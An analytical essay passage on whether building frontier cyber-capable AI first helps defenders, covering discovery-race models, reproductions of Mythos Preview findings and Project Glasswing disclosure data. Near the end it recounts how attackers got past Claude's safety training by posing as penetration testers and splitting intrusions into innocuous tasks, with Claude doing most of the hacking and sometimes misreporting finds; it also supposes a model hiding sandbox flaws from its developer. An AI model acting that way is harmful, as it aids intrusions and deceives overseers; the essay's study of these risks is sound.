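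*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) presents a model that reverses the pattern in Garfinkel and Dafoe's. The defender may start with the advantage, but attackers can use AI to erode its AI defences, so each extra unit of attack achieves more when there is more AI defence to erode. The defender can then reduce its own advantage by spending more on AI defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model better describes defenders who remove flaws, but this one seems a better fit for defences that watch for attacks, because an attacker who learns to fool the monitor gains access to everything behind it.

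#### Old code and new code

Some evidence supports the idea of a limited stock of flaws. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) recounts a study in which Ozment and Schechter followed the OpenBSD operating system for seven and a half years. The rate at which people reported flaws in its original code fell significantly, although the median flaw had survived for at least 2.6 years. A more recent example is curl, a widely used data-transfer program. When its maintainer had Mythos Preview scan the code, the model found one minor flaw, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay by a former penetration tester. Other AI tools had already found a dozen or more flaws, and people have rewritten the average line of curl more than four times.

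The result was very different for Firefox, a much larger and more complicated program. Of the 423 security flaws its developers fixed in April 2026, the same essay attributes 271 to Mythos Preview. In OpenBSD, the 27-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found was already in the code when Ozment and Schechter were counting. A falling number of reports can therefore be misleading, because it may mean only that people are running out of flaws they know how to find.

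Garfinkel and Dafoe's calculation also leaves out new code, and *Vulnerability Abundance* objects that new code keeps refilling the stock. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, show mathematically what difference this makes. They have attacks on AI systems in mind, such as malicious prompts, but the reasoning works for any list of weaknesses. Suppose there are N weaknesses, and in each round of testing the defender has at least a probability ε of finding any given one that remains. Suppose too that every repair works and lasts. The probability that anything is still open after t rounds is then at most

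N × (1 − ε)^t

If defenders have a 5% chance in each round of closing any given weakness, about 200 rounds are enough to bring the chance that any of 1,000 weaknesses remains open below 5%. If the list keeps growing without limit, defenders still close each weakness eventually, but there may always be another one open.

This proof does not require the defender to be stronger than the attacker, but it does require ε to be above zero for every weakness. A model that reads a flawed function without detecting the flaw does not meet that condition. The evidence suggests that defenders could one day remove nearly all the flaws in a small, stable program. For software as a whole, they would have to remove flaws faster than programmers add them, as Garfinkel and Dafoe acknowledge. AI may help if it writes safer code, but it also lets people write much more code.

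### What each side has that the other lacks

So far the two sides have differed only in how fast they search and when they start. Real defenders and attackers each have other advantages.

A company that sells closed software has the source code, while outsiders have only the machine code that the computer runs. Kim and colleagues' tests give some idea of how much such information helps. GPT-6 Sol found 37% fewer flaws without the program's symbols, which are labels linking pieces of machine code to the names programmers gave them. Without a disassembler, a tool that turns machine code into readable instructions, it found 67% fewer. The developer has both the symbols and the source code. Developers don't have this advantage with open-source software such as OpenBSD, because everyone can read the same code.

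Defenders can also change the system, while attackers have to deal with it as it is. A system's owner can delete an old feature, disconnect a machine from the internet or put a second barrier behind the first. Deleting a feature removes its flaws, including any that nobody has found.

Defenders can also get a head start. Software companies can test a program before releasing it, which gives them until release day to look for flaws in new code. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes this as routine at AISLE, a security company whose AI system checks proposed changes to curl and to the encryption library OpenSSL. An AI developer can also give defenders a new model before anyone else, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing.

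Finally, defenders may need less capability because finding a flaw is often easier than turning it into a serious attack. Anthropic reports that every model it ran on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs, could trigger the flaws, but only Claude Opus 4.6 and later models made any progress towards a working attack. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) tested small models that people can run on their own machines. These models often found the vulnerable function and the missing check but failed to construct the exact input that would trigger the flaw. A programmer who knows which check is missing can usually add it, while an attacker with the same knowledge still has most of the work to do.

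Attackers have a very large advantage because they may need only one flaw. In the illustrative model, a six-month head start for defenders and instant fixes cut attackers' chance of reaching a given flaw first to 15%. If the program has 20 such flaws, attackers have a 96% chance of reaching at least one first. Even with instant fixes, defenders would need a lead of more than 13 months to have an even chance of reaching all 20 first.

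Defenders are often better off than this suggests, because an attacker needs more than one flaw to break into a well-built system. Anthropic describes a browser attack in which Mythos Preview had to combine four flaws. Fixing any of them would have stopped that attack, at least until the attacker found a replacement. Extra layers of protection therefore help a defender much as a longer lead does, and they work against flaws that nobody has found.

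Slow patching is the attackers' other advantage. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense* cites research on flaws that attackers were exploiting before developers had a patch. After someone detected the attack, the flaw stayed unpatched for a median of 9 days, but some flaws stayed open far longer, which raised the mean to 34. Users then needed more time to install the patch.

### Attempts to repeat Mythos's findings with weaker models

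Soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, several companies and researchers tried to find the flaws it had found, using models that anyone could use. If they had all succeeded, premise 2 would look weak, at least for finding flaws. Their results vary widely, mostly because they gave the models very different amounts of help.

Fort gave the models the most help. He gave each one only the function that contained the flaw, explained what the function did and asked whether it was secure. All eight models he tried found a flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, that let an outsider take complete control of a machine. The smallest, an open-weight model, costs 11 cents per million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words. Only one of the eight worked out the full OpenBSD flaw, even though he told them to consider what happens when sequence numbers wrap around, which is central to the flaw.

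After a reader objected, Fort also showed six of the models the repaired FreeBSD function. Five of them wrongly called it vulnerable at least once in three tries, and three did so every time. A model like that would be hard to use on a whole system. In a program with 10,000 functions and five real flaws, a model that wrongly flagged 30% of safe functions would give maintainers about 3,000 false alarms. Fort accepts this point and concludes that the model matters less than the software that chooses what it examines and checks its answers, a kind of software that AISLE sells.

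Semgrep, which also sells tools for finding flaws, gave the models less help. In its *Needles and haystacks* (2026), five models received the whole file containing each flaw and had eight attempts at it. None gave a fully correct answer for either the FreeBSD or the OpenBSD flaw. They came much closer when given only the relevant function, but even then Claude Opus 4.6 fully explained the OpenBSD flaw in only one of eight attempts.

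David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, ran a more controlled version with six flaws. They gave three models the right file, tools for reading the code and three attempts at each flaw. The models succeeded in 6 of 54 attempts. GPT-5.5 succeeded five times, a Claude model once and the open-weight Kimi K2 never. The paper calls the Claude model Opus 4.7, but the identifier it lists belongs to Opus 4, which is about a year older. Each stage of the search was limited to 15 minutes, which may partly explain the low score. Most failures occurred because the models settled too early on other suspicious code.

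Better software around the model seems to help. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* used an open-source agent for less than $30 per file. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both reproduced the FreeBSD flaw and flaws in the encryption library Botan, and Opus 4.6 also reproduced the OpenBSD one. Both models only partly reproduced flaws in the video software FFmpeg and the encryption library wolfSSL. *Code-Augur* (2026) used an open-weight DeepSeek model and reports taking a little over two hours and $1.39 to find a wolfSSL flaw that Mythos Preview had discovered. In APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), a researcher credits the workflow around commercial models for his results.

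A fairer test is to search without knowing where the flaw is. AISLE's *System Over Model* describes a simple program that has small models scan a whole codebase. The program repeatedly detected the FreeBSD flaw and found new FreeBSD flaws that the maintainers confirmed. AISLE also reported possible flaws in OpenBSD, but *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* notes that AISLE did not claim to have found the famous one.

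The FreeBSD flaw is a textbook case, in which a program copies data into a space without checking that it fits. The OpenBSD flaw is far subtler. Weaker models seem able to find simple flaws, though slowly or with false alarms, and a defender can compensate by running them many times and checking the results. The evidence for subtle flaws is mixed, and anyone who repeats a discovery has the advantage of knowing that a flaw exists.

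Rankings also depend on the type of flaw, and for one common website flaw, defenders did not need the restricted model, Mythos Preview. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* tested models on this flaw, which lets a user see another person's data by changing an identifier in a request. Mythos Preview found 13.9% of these flaws. Claude Opus 4.7, an ordinary commercial model, found 23.5% with the same rate of false alarms, and the newer Claude Opus 5 found 38.2%. GPT-5.6 Terra found 29.4% at $2.84 a run.

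These results weaken the case for building first, but attackers can also use the same cheap models with the same kind of software around them. Withholding a new model gives less protection the more that older models can find.

### Doing without a stronger model

Some defences don't depend on finding flaws before attackers do. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a mathematical study of the risks that AI agents pose to finance, distinguishes detecting attacks from removing a dangerous possibility altogether. Defenders have to improve detection each time attackers improve. Removing the possibility protects against it at every later level of capability, so defenders don't have to keep regaining a lead.

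Memory-safe programming languages are a good example. In older languages such as C, code can copy 300 bytes into a space meant for 128, and the extra bytes overwrite whatever comes next in memory. An attacker who chooses those bytes carefully can take over the machine. The FreeBSD flaw worked this way. A memory-safe language such as Rust checks the length and blocks the copy. The program may stop, but the attacker doesn't gain control.

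Old operating systems contain millions of lines of C, and rewriting them in safe languages takes years and can introduce new mistakes. Most programs in safe languages also contain some unsafe sections. And no language stops a website from showing one customer another customer's data if its code tells it to.

Formal verification goes further by proving mathematically that a program meets a precise written description of what it must or must not do, for every possible input. This could cover the website mistake too, if someone thought to write down that customers may see only their own data. The proof can't catch mistakes in the description or requirements missing from it. *Code-Augur* proposes a related method that takes less work, in which an AI agent infers the rules a piece of code relies on and stores them alongside it. Later programmers, or their tools, can then check whether a change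 would break one.

A strong model would speed up both the rewriting and the proofs, so these defences may not free defenders from frontier AI entirely, but they do change how defenders have to use it. A small, simple program can check a finished proof, whoever or whatever wrote it, so one well-guarded laboratory could produce proofs and rewritten code for everyone else without releasing the model. Defenders also wouldn't need that model before attackers had theirs, provided they finished the work before attackers could exploit the old code.

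Defenders could also use specialised models. *Look Here, Then Decide* (2026) describes small models that only assess possible memory flaws. They run on ordinary graphics cards and search code at scale. Losing such a model to attackers would be far less worrying than losing one that can plan and carry out an intrusion. General models, however, seem to have a minimum useful size. In *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, models with fewer than 27 billion parameters solved none of the harder problems, although newer generations did better than older ones.

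#### People to write and install fixes

One substitute for capability is more people to fix known flaws. Suppose a company's engineers can fix 50 flaws a month and its new AI model finds 80. The backlog grows by 30 a month, so after six months 180 flaws are waiting, and the next one found will wait more than three and a half months. In the race model, the stronger AI model has increased m, which cancels some of the benefit of the lead. Hiring enough engineers at the start to fix 80 a month would prevent the backlog.

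*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models this in more detail, with new code constantly adding flaws and overworked staff getting worse at deciding which to fix first. It concludes that finding flaws faster is not enough, and recommends faster repairs, smaller targets and fewer connections through which a break-in could spread. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) treats finding and patching as separate bottlenecks, so doubling the speed of one does little good if the other is the limiting step. In its model, the number of attackers going after a flaw can also grow until the flaw is patched. According to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), the public results from Mythos Preview suggest that the bottleneck is already moving from finding flaws to judging, ranking and fixing them.

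This weakens premise 2 in practice. A hospital with hundreds of known, unpatched flaws gains little from a model that finds a hundred more. Until the known flaws are fixed, its money is better spent on staff. But a stronger model may well be the best purchase for a company like Google, which can repair its software quickly and already employs people skilled at finding flaws.

### When the remedy takes longer than the attack

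The head start works in the illustrative model because m is less than L, so that defenders can finish at least some repairs before attackers begin. When m is greater than L, the probability that attackers get there first becomes

1 − e^(−a(m − L)) × d / (a + d)

With both rates still at 0.2 and a remedy that takes twelve months, a six-month head start for defenders lowers the attackers' chance of finishing first only from 95% to 85%. When fixes were instant, the same head start lowered it from 50% to 15%.

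In biology, a defender has to develop a vaccine or treatment, test it on people, manufacture it and distribute it. AI can shorten only some of these steps, and an attacker with a working pathogen doesn't need any of them. Even the first Covid-19 vaccine, which came extraordinarily fast, reached British patients eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome.

A defender with a more capable model may still be unable to produce a remedy. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that a very capable protein model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model. The paper adds that when a technology approaches a performance ceiling, the leader has little advantage left. The outcome then depends on whether the technology favours attack or defence.

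Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to later research, but their conditions suggest why these attacks are hard to defend against. Defenders would have to cover nearly every possible pathogen, and each remedy would have to work almost completely. A vaccine usually protects against one disease and doesn't reach everybody. General measures such as cleaner indoor air come closer to that coverage because they reduce the spread of many pathogens, including ones nobody has designed yet.

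Even so, governments may not pay for such measures in time. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos National Laboratory suggest a distributed system for producing countermeasures quickly if dangerous biological or chemical agents become widely available. But they observe that countries have always been reluctant to pay for protection against threats that may never appear. They are no more hopeful about keeping dangerous capabilities from attackers, because safeguards on models are brittle and open models are not far behind the best.

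The danger is close enough to affect what developers do. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. If premise 2 fails in biology, its failure does not support building first, because the stronger system would create a danger that it could not remedy in time.

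### When the attacker is an AI

If the attacker is the developer's own newest model, acting against the developer's wishes, the defender has no head start and L is zero. With both rates at 0.2 and three months needed for each fix, the formula gives the attacker a 73% chance of finding a given flaw before it is fixed. The rates might not stay equal, either, since a model can run many copies of itself and search at any hour.

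Defenders could also lose one of their usual advantages. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that defenders benefit when both sides tend to find the same flaws, as they might if both used the same AI. But this helps only if the defenders' copy reports the flaws it finds. A model trying to break out could find a weakness in its surroundings and not report it.

In the second half of Majumdar and Chavan's analysis, a defender invests in finding and repairing weaknesses until searching for them is no longer worth the attacker's effort. This assumes the attacker weighs effort against reward. Generous and colleagues warn that a powerful rogue AI would have different motivations from a human enemy and might be impossible to deter.

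The defender's best opportunity comes before it switches the new model on, when it can use older models and human experts to search the computers that will run it, repair the flaws they find and remove whatever isn't needed. This restores a head start on flaws the older models can detect. If only the new model can detect a flaw, d is zero, and the developer has to rely on barriers that would hold even if such a flaw existed.

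## What a head start bought: the Project Glasswing evidence

Premise 3 is that a careful builder can turn a lead into protection. The best-measured test so far is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* describes as giving defenders a "head start". The software industry publicly records the flaws it discloses, so outsiders can measure what the partners did with their early access to Claude Mythos Preview.

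### Who got the model, and when

The twelve launch partners were Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also let more than 40 other organisations, which it did not name, use the model to search their own software and open-source code. It offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It hoped to release models of similar ability to the public once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous uses.

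Many partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement on 7 April, so the head start began in about March 2026. IBM joined in May, and on 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the newcomers included suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. It also expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. If that forecast is right, defenders would have a lead of roughly 9 to 15 months, counted from March.

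### How far ahead Mythos Preview was

Early access gave the partners an advantage only where other models couldn't do the same work. Two government bodies tested this.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that Mythos Preview solved 73% of the institute's expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, which no model could solve before April 2025. The model took complete control of the institute's simulated corporate network in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on a second network, Cooling Tower, which imitates an industrial site. It got stuck in the ordinary office computers there, so the result is weak evidence of its skill with industrial equipment.

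Anthropic later gave the institute a newer version of the same model. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version took over the corporate network in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. Some of the reports about how good Mythos Preview was conflict because there were two versions. Epoch AI adds that several of the tests people first used to compare Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were so easy that they couldn't distinguish the two models.

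The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, used harder ones. On ExploitBench, the set of known Chrome flaws, it gave each model the flawed code and the patch, as in an n-day attack, and asked for the most powerful exploit the model could build. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives these scores, with the developers' extra layers of safeguards switched off for the three American models:

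| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building attacks (ExploitBench) | 57.2% | 40.7% | 38.1% | 21.4% |
| Difficult capture-the-flag challenges | 65.6% | 70.5% | 48.4% | 39.3% |

Mythos Preview was clearly best at building attacks. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher on the capture-the-flag challenges, although the difference is small enough to be chance. GPT-5.5 also took over UK AISI's corporate network in three of ten attempts, as often as the first version of Mythos Preview had. OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 on 23 April, sixteen days after Anthropic announced Glasswing.

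Within weeks, then, OpenAI's commercial model, GPT-5.5, was nearly as capable as Anthropic's at some kinds of attack. OpenAI restricts dangerous cyber work in the public version, so the defenders' head start depended on OpenAI's safeguards as well as on Anthropic's decision to hold its model back.

The lead over open-weight models was longer. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and CAISI judged it about as good at cyber tasks as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. Another Chinese model, Kimi K3, has since done better than GLM-5.2 in joint tests by CAISI and UK AISI, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits.

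### Counting the flaws

Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London measured what the partners did with their access. His study, *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense* (November 2026), uses records of 177,104 flaws disclosed since January 2024. Each record lists the date and the software company affected, usually the severity, and often the person who found the flaw.

Mosk compares 13 Glasswing firms (the launch partners and IBM) with 267 Chinese firms. Anthropic had barred Chinese-controlled companies from all its models in September 2025, so none of them could have had Mythos Preview. He looks at each firm's monthly disclosures from October 2025 to September 2026, six months before the launch and six months after.

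The method, called difference-in-differences, compares growth in the two groups. Suppose Glasswing firms went from 30 flaws a month to 60 while Chinese firms went from 5 to 6. An industry-wide trend might explain growth of a fifth, and the method would credit the rest, about 67%, to access. Mosk's version estimates the equation

log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access + error

where N is the number of flaws in a firm's products that became public that month, and "access" is 1 for a Glasswing firm once it had joined and 0 otherwise. The firm effect allows for some firms always disclosing more than others, and the month effect removes anything that affected all of them at once.

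Mosk estimates β at 0.784, which means Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms. For the average Glasswing firm, which had been disclosing 29 flaws a month, that was about 36 more a month. Disclosures of flaws that could do above-average damage increased the most, to about two and a half times their earlier number. The model also found harder flaws than the kind that makes a program crash. Disclosures of mistakes that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing check on who may see a file, rose about as much.

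Several checks support the result. When Mosk pretended that the launch had happened a year earlier, he found no effect. The firms don't seem to have been clearing out old reports either, since the median time between reserving an identifier for a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22. Published finds by their own security teams rose from about 4 a month per firm to 32. Leaving out any one Glasswing firm changes the estimate only modestly, although Microsoft and Google accounted for about two thirds of the group's disclosures from June to September.

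#### How much of the rise was due to Mythos

The effect looks smaller when Mosk compares the Glasswing firms with 26 large non-Chinese firms, such as Oracle, Adobe and Intel. Disclosures by Glasswing firms rose by about 40% relative to theirs. He had to end this comparison at the end of May because some of the 26 may have joined the programme in June.

Timing probably explains part of the gap, since the effect relative to Chinese firms was also weaker in April and May than later. But the non-Chinese firms also had access to better AI than the Chinese ones, including GPT-5.5 from late April. Some of them soon caught up in the number of flaws they disclosed. Oracle disclosed 28 flaws per month before the launch, 67 per month in April and May, and more than 700 per month from June to September. Epoch AI counted about 2,500 serious flaws disclosed by notable organisations in July, roughly five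 times the highest monthly figure before the Mythos announcement.

Another of Mosk's tests separates the effect of Mythos Preview from that of Opus 4.6, which any non-Chinese firm could buy from February. When he allows for a separate jump starting that month, the rise linked to Mythos falls to about 63%, and the February jump is about 57%. The February figure may overstate the effect of Opus 4.6, because it includes March, when partners were already trying Mythos Preview. Even so, a model on general sale may have produced a good share of the improvement.

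People outside the firms also reported three times as many flaws in Glasswing products as before. These reports added more to the total than the firms' own teams did. Some may have come from other partners, but independent researchers had only public models. The restricted model helped, but even without it, defenders would have found many more flaws in 2026 than before.

### Where the outside researchers went

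Large software companies pay outside researchers rewards, known as bug bounties, for reporting flaws. If a company's own AI finds the flaws first, those researchers lose income and might give up the work, which would weaken defence everywhere else.

Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers whom software companies had credited with at least one flaw in 2024. After the launch, a researcher who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code than expected, and about two and a half times as many as expected in the code of other non-Chinese firms. The expected numbers are based on researchers who had not worked on Glasswing firms' code at all. Researchers were no more likely than before to stop reporting altogether. Outside reports to Glasswing firms still tripled because most of the new ones came from people with no credited finds in 2024.

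Some of the benefit therefore reached companies that never had the model, but probably not much. Even the researchers who had concentrated on Glasswing code reported only about one fewer flaw there every two years, because most of them find very few. Part of the decline may also come from a gradual shift that began in 2025, before Mythos Preview existed.

### The queue for fixes

Finding more flaws could have swamped the people who fix them. Mosk looked at flaws reported to software companies by the Zero Day Initiative, which buys the reports from researchers. Before the launch, Glasswing firms typically took about 110 days to fix these flaws. They were no slower afterward, and Mosk can rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. The main Linux distributions still passed fixes on to users with a median delay of one day.

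In the discovery-race model, 110 days is the time to fix, m. That is shorter than a lead of nine months or more, so a large company that starts promptly can protect its customers before the lead ends, provided they install the fix.

These measurements cover only flaws that someone has fixed and disclosed. By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they considered serious. Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms, and at that rate 10,000 would take 21 months. The comparison is rough because the 10,000 flaws belong to about fifty organisations, but most were plainly still waiting to be fixed or disclosed. Anthropic acknowledged that the limit on progress was no longer finding flaws but checking, reporting and patching them.

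Its figures for open-source software show that the work slows down after the model flags a flaw. By May, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 projects and rated 6,202 of them serious. People, mostly at outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of the serious ones and confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the volunteers and companies that maintain the software, and they had patched 75.

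Anthropic gave three explanations for the low number. The industry normally allows 90 days before publishing a flaw, and much of that time had not passed. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. The company also said that maintainers were overloaded, partly by poor AI-generated bug reports from other people, and that some had asked it to send reports more slowly. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) found the data "fishy" and objected that the company was withholding details while asking for trust.

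Anthropic's public dashboard makes it possible to see what happened after those 90 days. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied the figures for 22 May to a security mailing list, and Anthropic (2026) gives the later ones:

| Open-source flaws of all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
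| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Each month, Anthropic was reporting about 650 flaws and learning of about 100 patches, so the backlog tripled. The 90-day convention no longer explains the backlog, because even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of those flaws would still have had no known patch more than five months later.

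The security company VulnCheck audited the same records and thinks the position is worse. It concluded that Anthropic had passed on less than 10% of its findings to maintainers. It also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them, presumably because someone else had spotted them. If others can find the same flaws, attackers may too, so each month of delay shortens the head start.

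*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity put the number of fixes after seven months at only 217. That figure can't include every fix the programme produced, because Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic's own total of 629 is also incomplete, because it covers only open-source projects and leaves out what companies such as Microsoft and Google fixed in their own products.

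Part of the difference between companies and volunteers is that a company can order its engineers to fix flaws in its own code. In May, Anthropic reported that business customers had used Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. That is over three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched from Anthropic's reports by November. More paid maintainers would probably have done more to protect much of the software the world depends on than a longer lead or a stronger model.

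### What attackers did during the lead

Twice as many disclosures could have led to more n-day attacks. To test this, Mosk used two catalogues of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, one kept by VulnCheck and the other by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. That share then fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to Chinese firms. Most of the fall was in zero-days. Measured over three months instead of one, the fall was smaller and might have been due to chance. Relative to the large non-Chinese firms, the fall was clear over three months but uncertain over one. Mosk calls the decline suggestive.

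The *number* of exploited flaws did not change. Both before and after the launch, the Glasswing firms together disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. The share fell because the firms disclosed more flaws overall. For example, if attackers exploit 14 flaws, the share is 1.4% when companies disclose 1,000 flaws and 0.6% when they disclose 2,200.

The extra disclosures don't seem to have helped attackers much, even though working exploit code became public for about two thirds more Glasswing flaws than before. Attackers may know of more flaws than they have time to exploit.

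The Glasswing evidence doesn't show that the head start prevented attacks. If defenders were finding flaws before attackers could, the number of zero-days should eventually fall, and so far it hasn't. Mosk points out that a fall would take time to appear, because by April attackers had probably already prepared most of the zero-days they used in those months. His count of exploited flaws also covers only flaws published by the end of May. His figures for exploitation within three months are compatible with anything from a fall of about two thirds to a rise of nearly two fifths.

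#### Attacks in November 2026

More recent reports show some ways protection can fail even with a long head start. Because they describe individual attacks, they can't show whether attacks on the partners have become more or less common.

Markovic (2026), in *VMware vCenter zero-day exploited for months before patch (CVE-2026-123890)*, describes a suspected Chinese espionage group exploiting a flaw in VMware's vCenter, a program for managing large numbers of virtual computers. VMware's owner, Broadcom, is a launch partner and had been able to use Mythos Preview for at least seven months when the report came out on 20 November. This early access did not lead to a fix before the group began exploiting the flaw.

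By contrast, Cisco, another launch partner, had released a fix for a flaw in its BroadWorks telephone software, but attackers were breaking into systems whose owners had not installed it. According to The Hacker News' *Cisco BroadWorks and Openwave Flaws Actively Exploited Despite Available Patches* (2026), CISA gave federal agencies until 24 November to install the fix. In Mosk's data, a flaw like this counts as repaired once Cisco issues the patch.

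AI agents have also begun to exploit zero-days. The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026) reports that agents used one in MONAI Label, a tool for labelling medical images, to take full control of a machine. This suggests that defenders were losing exclusive access to such tools while thousands of reported flaws were still unpatched, though a single case doesn't establish that attackers now have anything as good as Mythos Preview.

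### What the comparison leaves out

Anthropic chose the firms it considered most important, and they are among the richest and most skilled software companies in the world. They already had security teams to check a model's reports and engineers to act on them. A regional hospital group given the same access might have gained far less, so Mosk's results are a poor guide to how much ordinary organisations would gain from a programme like this.

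His main comparison is also with firms that had their own AI, including Chinese models that UK AISI places four to seven months behind American ones. It therefore measures what a better model adds, which is the right comparison for deciding how far to extend access. The total benefit of AI to defenders, which it doesn't measure, is probably larger.

Judging the argument for building first requires a different comparison, with a world in which Anthropic never built Mythos Preview. In that world, the partners would have found fewer flaws in 2026, though Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 would still have found many. Attackers might have had to wait longer for comparable tools, or might have got them from another developer at about the same time. Mosk's Chinese firms can't stand in for that world, because they and their attackers operate in one where Mythos Preview exists.

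Another difficulty is that Mosk's data come mostly from months when attackers did not have Mythos Preview, apart from the unauthorised group that reached it through one of Anthropic's vendors. The flaws that partners removed will matter most once attackers have comparable models, which would have made those flaws easy to find. The benefit could therefore turn out larger than the 2026 figures show, and so could the harm, if Anthropic's work helped attackers get those models sooner.

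### Who was left unprotected

All twelve launch partners are headquartered in the United States. Anthropic's terms exclude Chinese- and Russian-controlled companies. Mosk compares the effect to an export control, except that a private company decided who would get the technology. Firms with access removed about twice as many hidden flaws from their products as the excluded firms did.

But people also depend on software from other countries. A Chinese hospital that runs Windows is safer when Microsoft fixes a flaw, if it installs the update. An American household with a router from the Chinese company Tenda gets no such help. Tenda and TOTOLINK, another router maker, have the most recorded flaws of any Chinese firms in Mosk's data. Attackers take over such routers in large numbers and use them as a network of infected devices, so leaving their makers out of the project can also endanger people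 who have never bought one.

Harm of this kind may take a long time to show up. The first evidence that attackers are using a flaw arrives a median of 175 days after disclosure for Chinese products, but on the same day for those of Glasswing firms. A study that looks one or three months ahead will miss most of the harm. Chinese companies have also been active, with disclosed flaws in their products rising from 157 a month in the six months before the launch to 193 in the six months after. But they will have to find the difficult flaws with weaker models, or wait until Chinese developers catch up.

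Glasswing also left out most organisations in friendly countries. The June expansion brought it to about 200 members, but Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need the most advanced cyber tools. Even if only 200,000 need them, the programme had reached about one in a thousand after two months.

This gap is less serious for organisations that mainly use other companies' products, because a few suppliers' fixes can protect millions of customers. It is more serious for those that write their own software or run old systems that no supplier maintains. Water, power and health organisations were poorly represented in the first group and missed nearly three months of the head start.

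In October, Anthropic widened access. Security teams can now apply for one of three levels, and the programme covers a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Members of Project Glasswing move to the Specialized Access level. Wider access extends the protection to more defenders, but it also gives Anthropic more customers to vet and more places from which the capability could leak.

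## How the defender's capability reaches attackers

Attackers can benefit from a defender's model without having a copy of it. They can use it under a false identity, train their own model on its answers, or learn from its success which approaches are worth trying. Premise 4 depends on how much of the capability reaches attackers in these ways, and on how soon they would have had it without the defender's work.

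### Attackers who use the developer's own service

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that hackers were using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations. The company concluded that the Chinese state sponsored them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded.

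The attackers got past Claude's safety training by claiming to work for legitimate security firms testing their clients' defences. Their own software also split each intrusion into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or trying a password, which looked harmless individually. Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and exploring the network behind it, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. Claude sometimes reported finding passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a discovery, so the attackers had to check its results.

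Anthropic could end these attackers' use of Claude by banning their accounts, but the attackers kept whatever they had stolen and, presumably, the software that had directed Claude. That software relied mostly on free hacking tools, and its makers could connect it to an open-weight model that nobody can switch off.

Anthropic says it keeps developing models that people can misuse like this because the same abilities make Claude crucial for defence, and notes that its investigators used Claude to analyse the data from this case. This example is weak because Claude had also carried out the attack. A better reason is that Anthropic could see the attackers at work and warn their targets, which it could not have done if they had run a model on their own computers.

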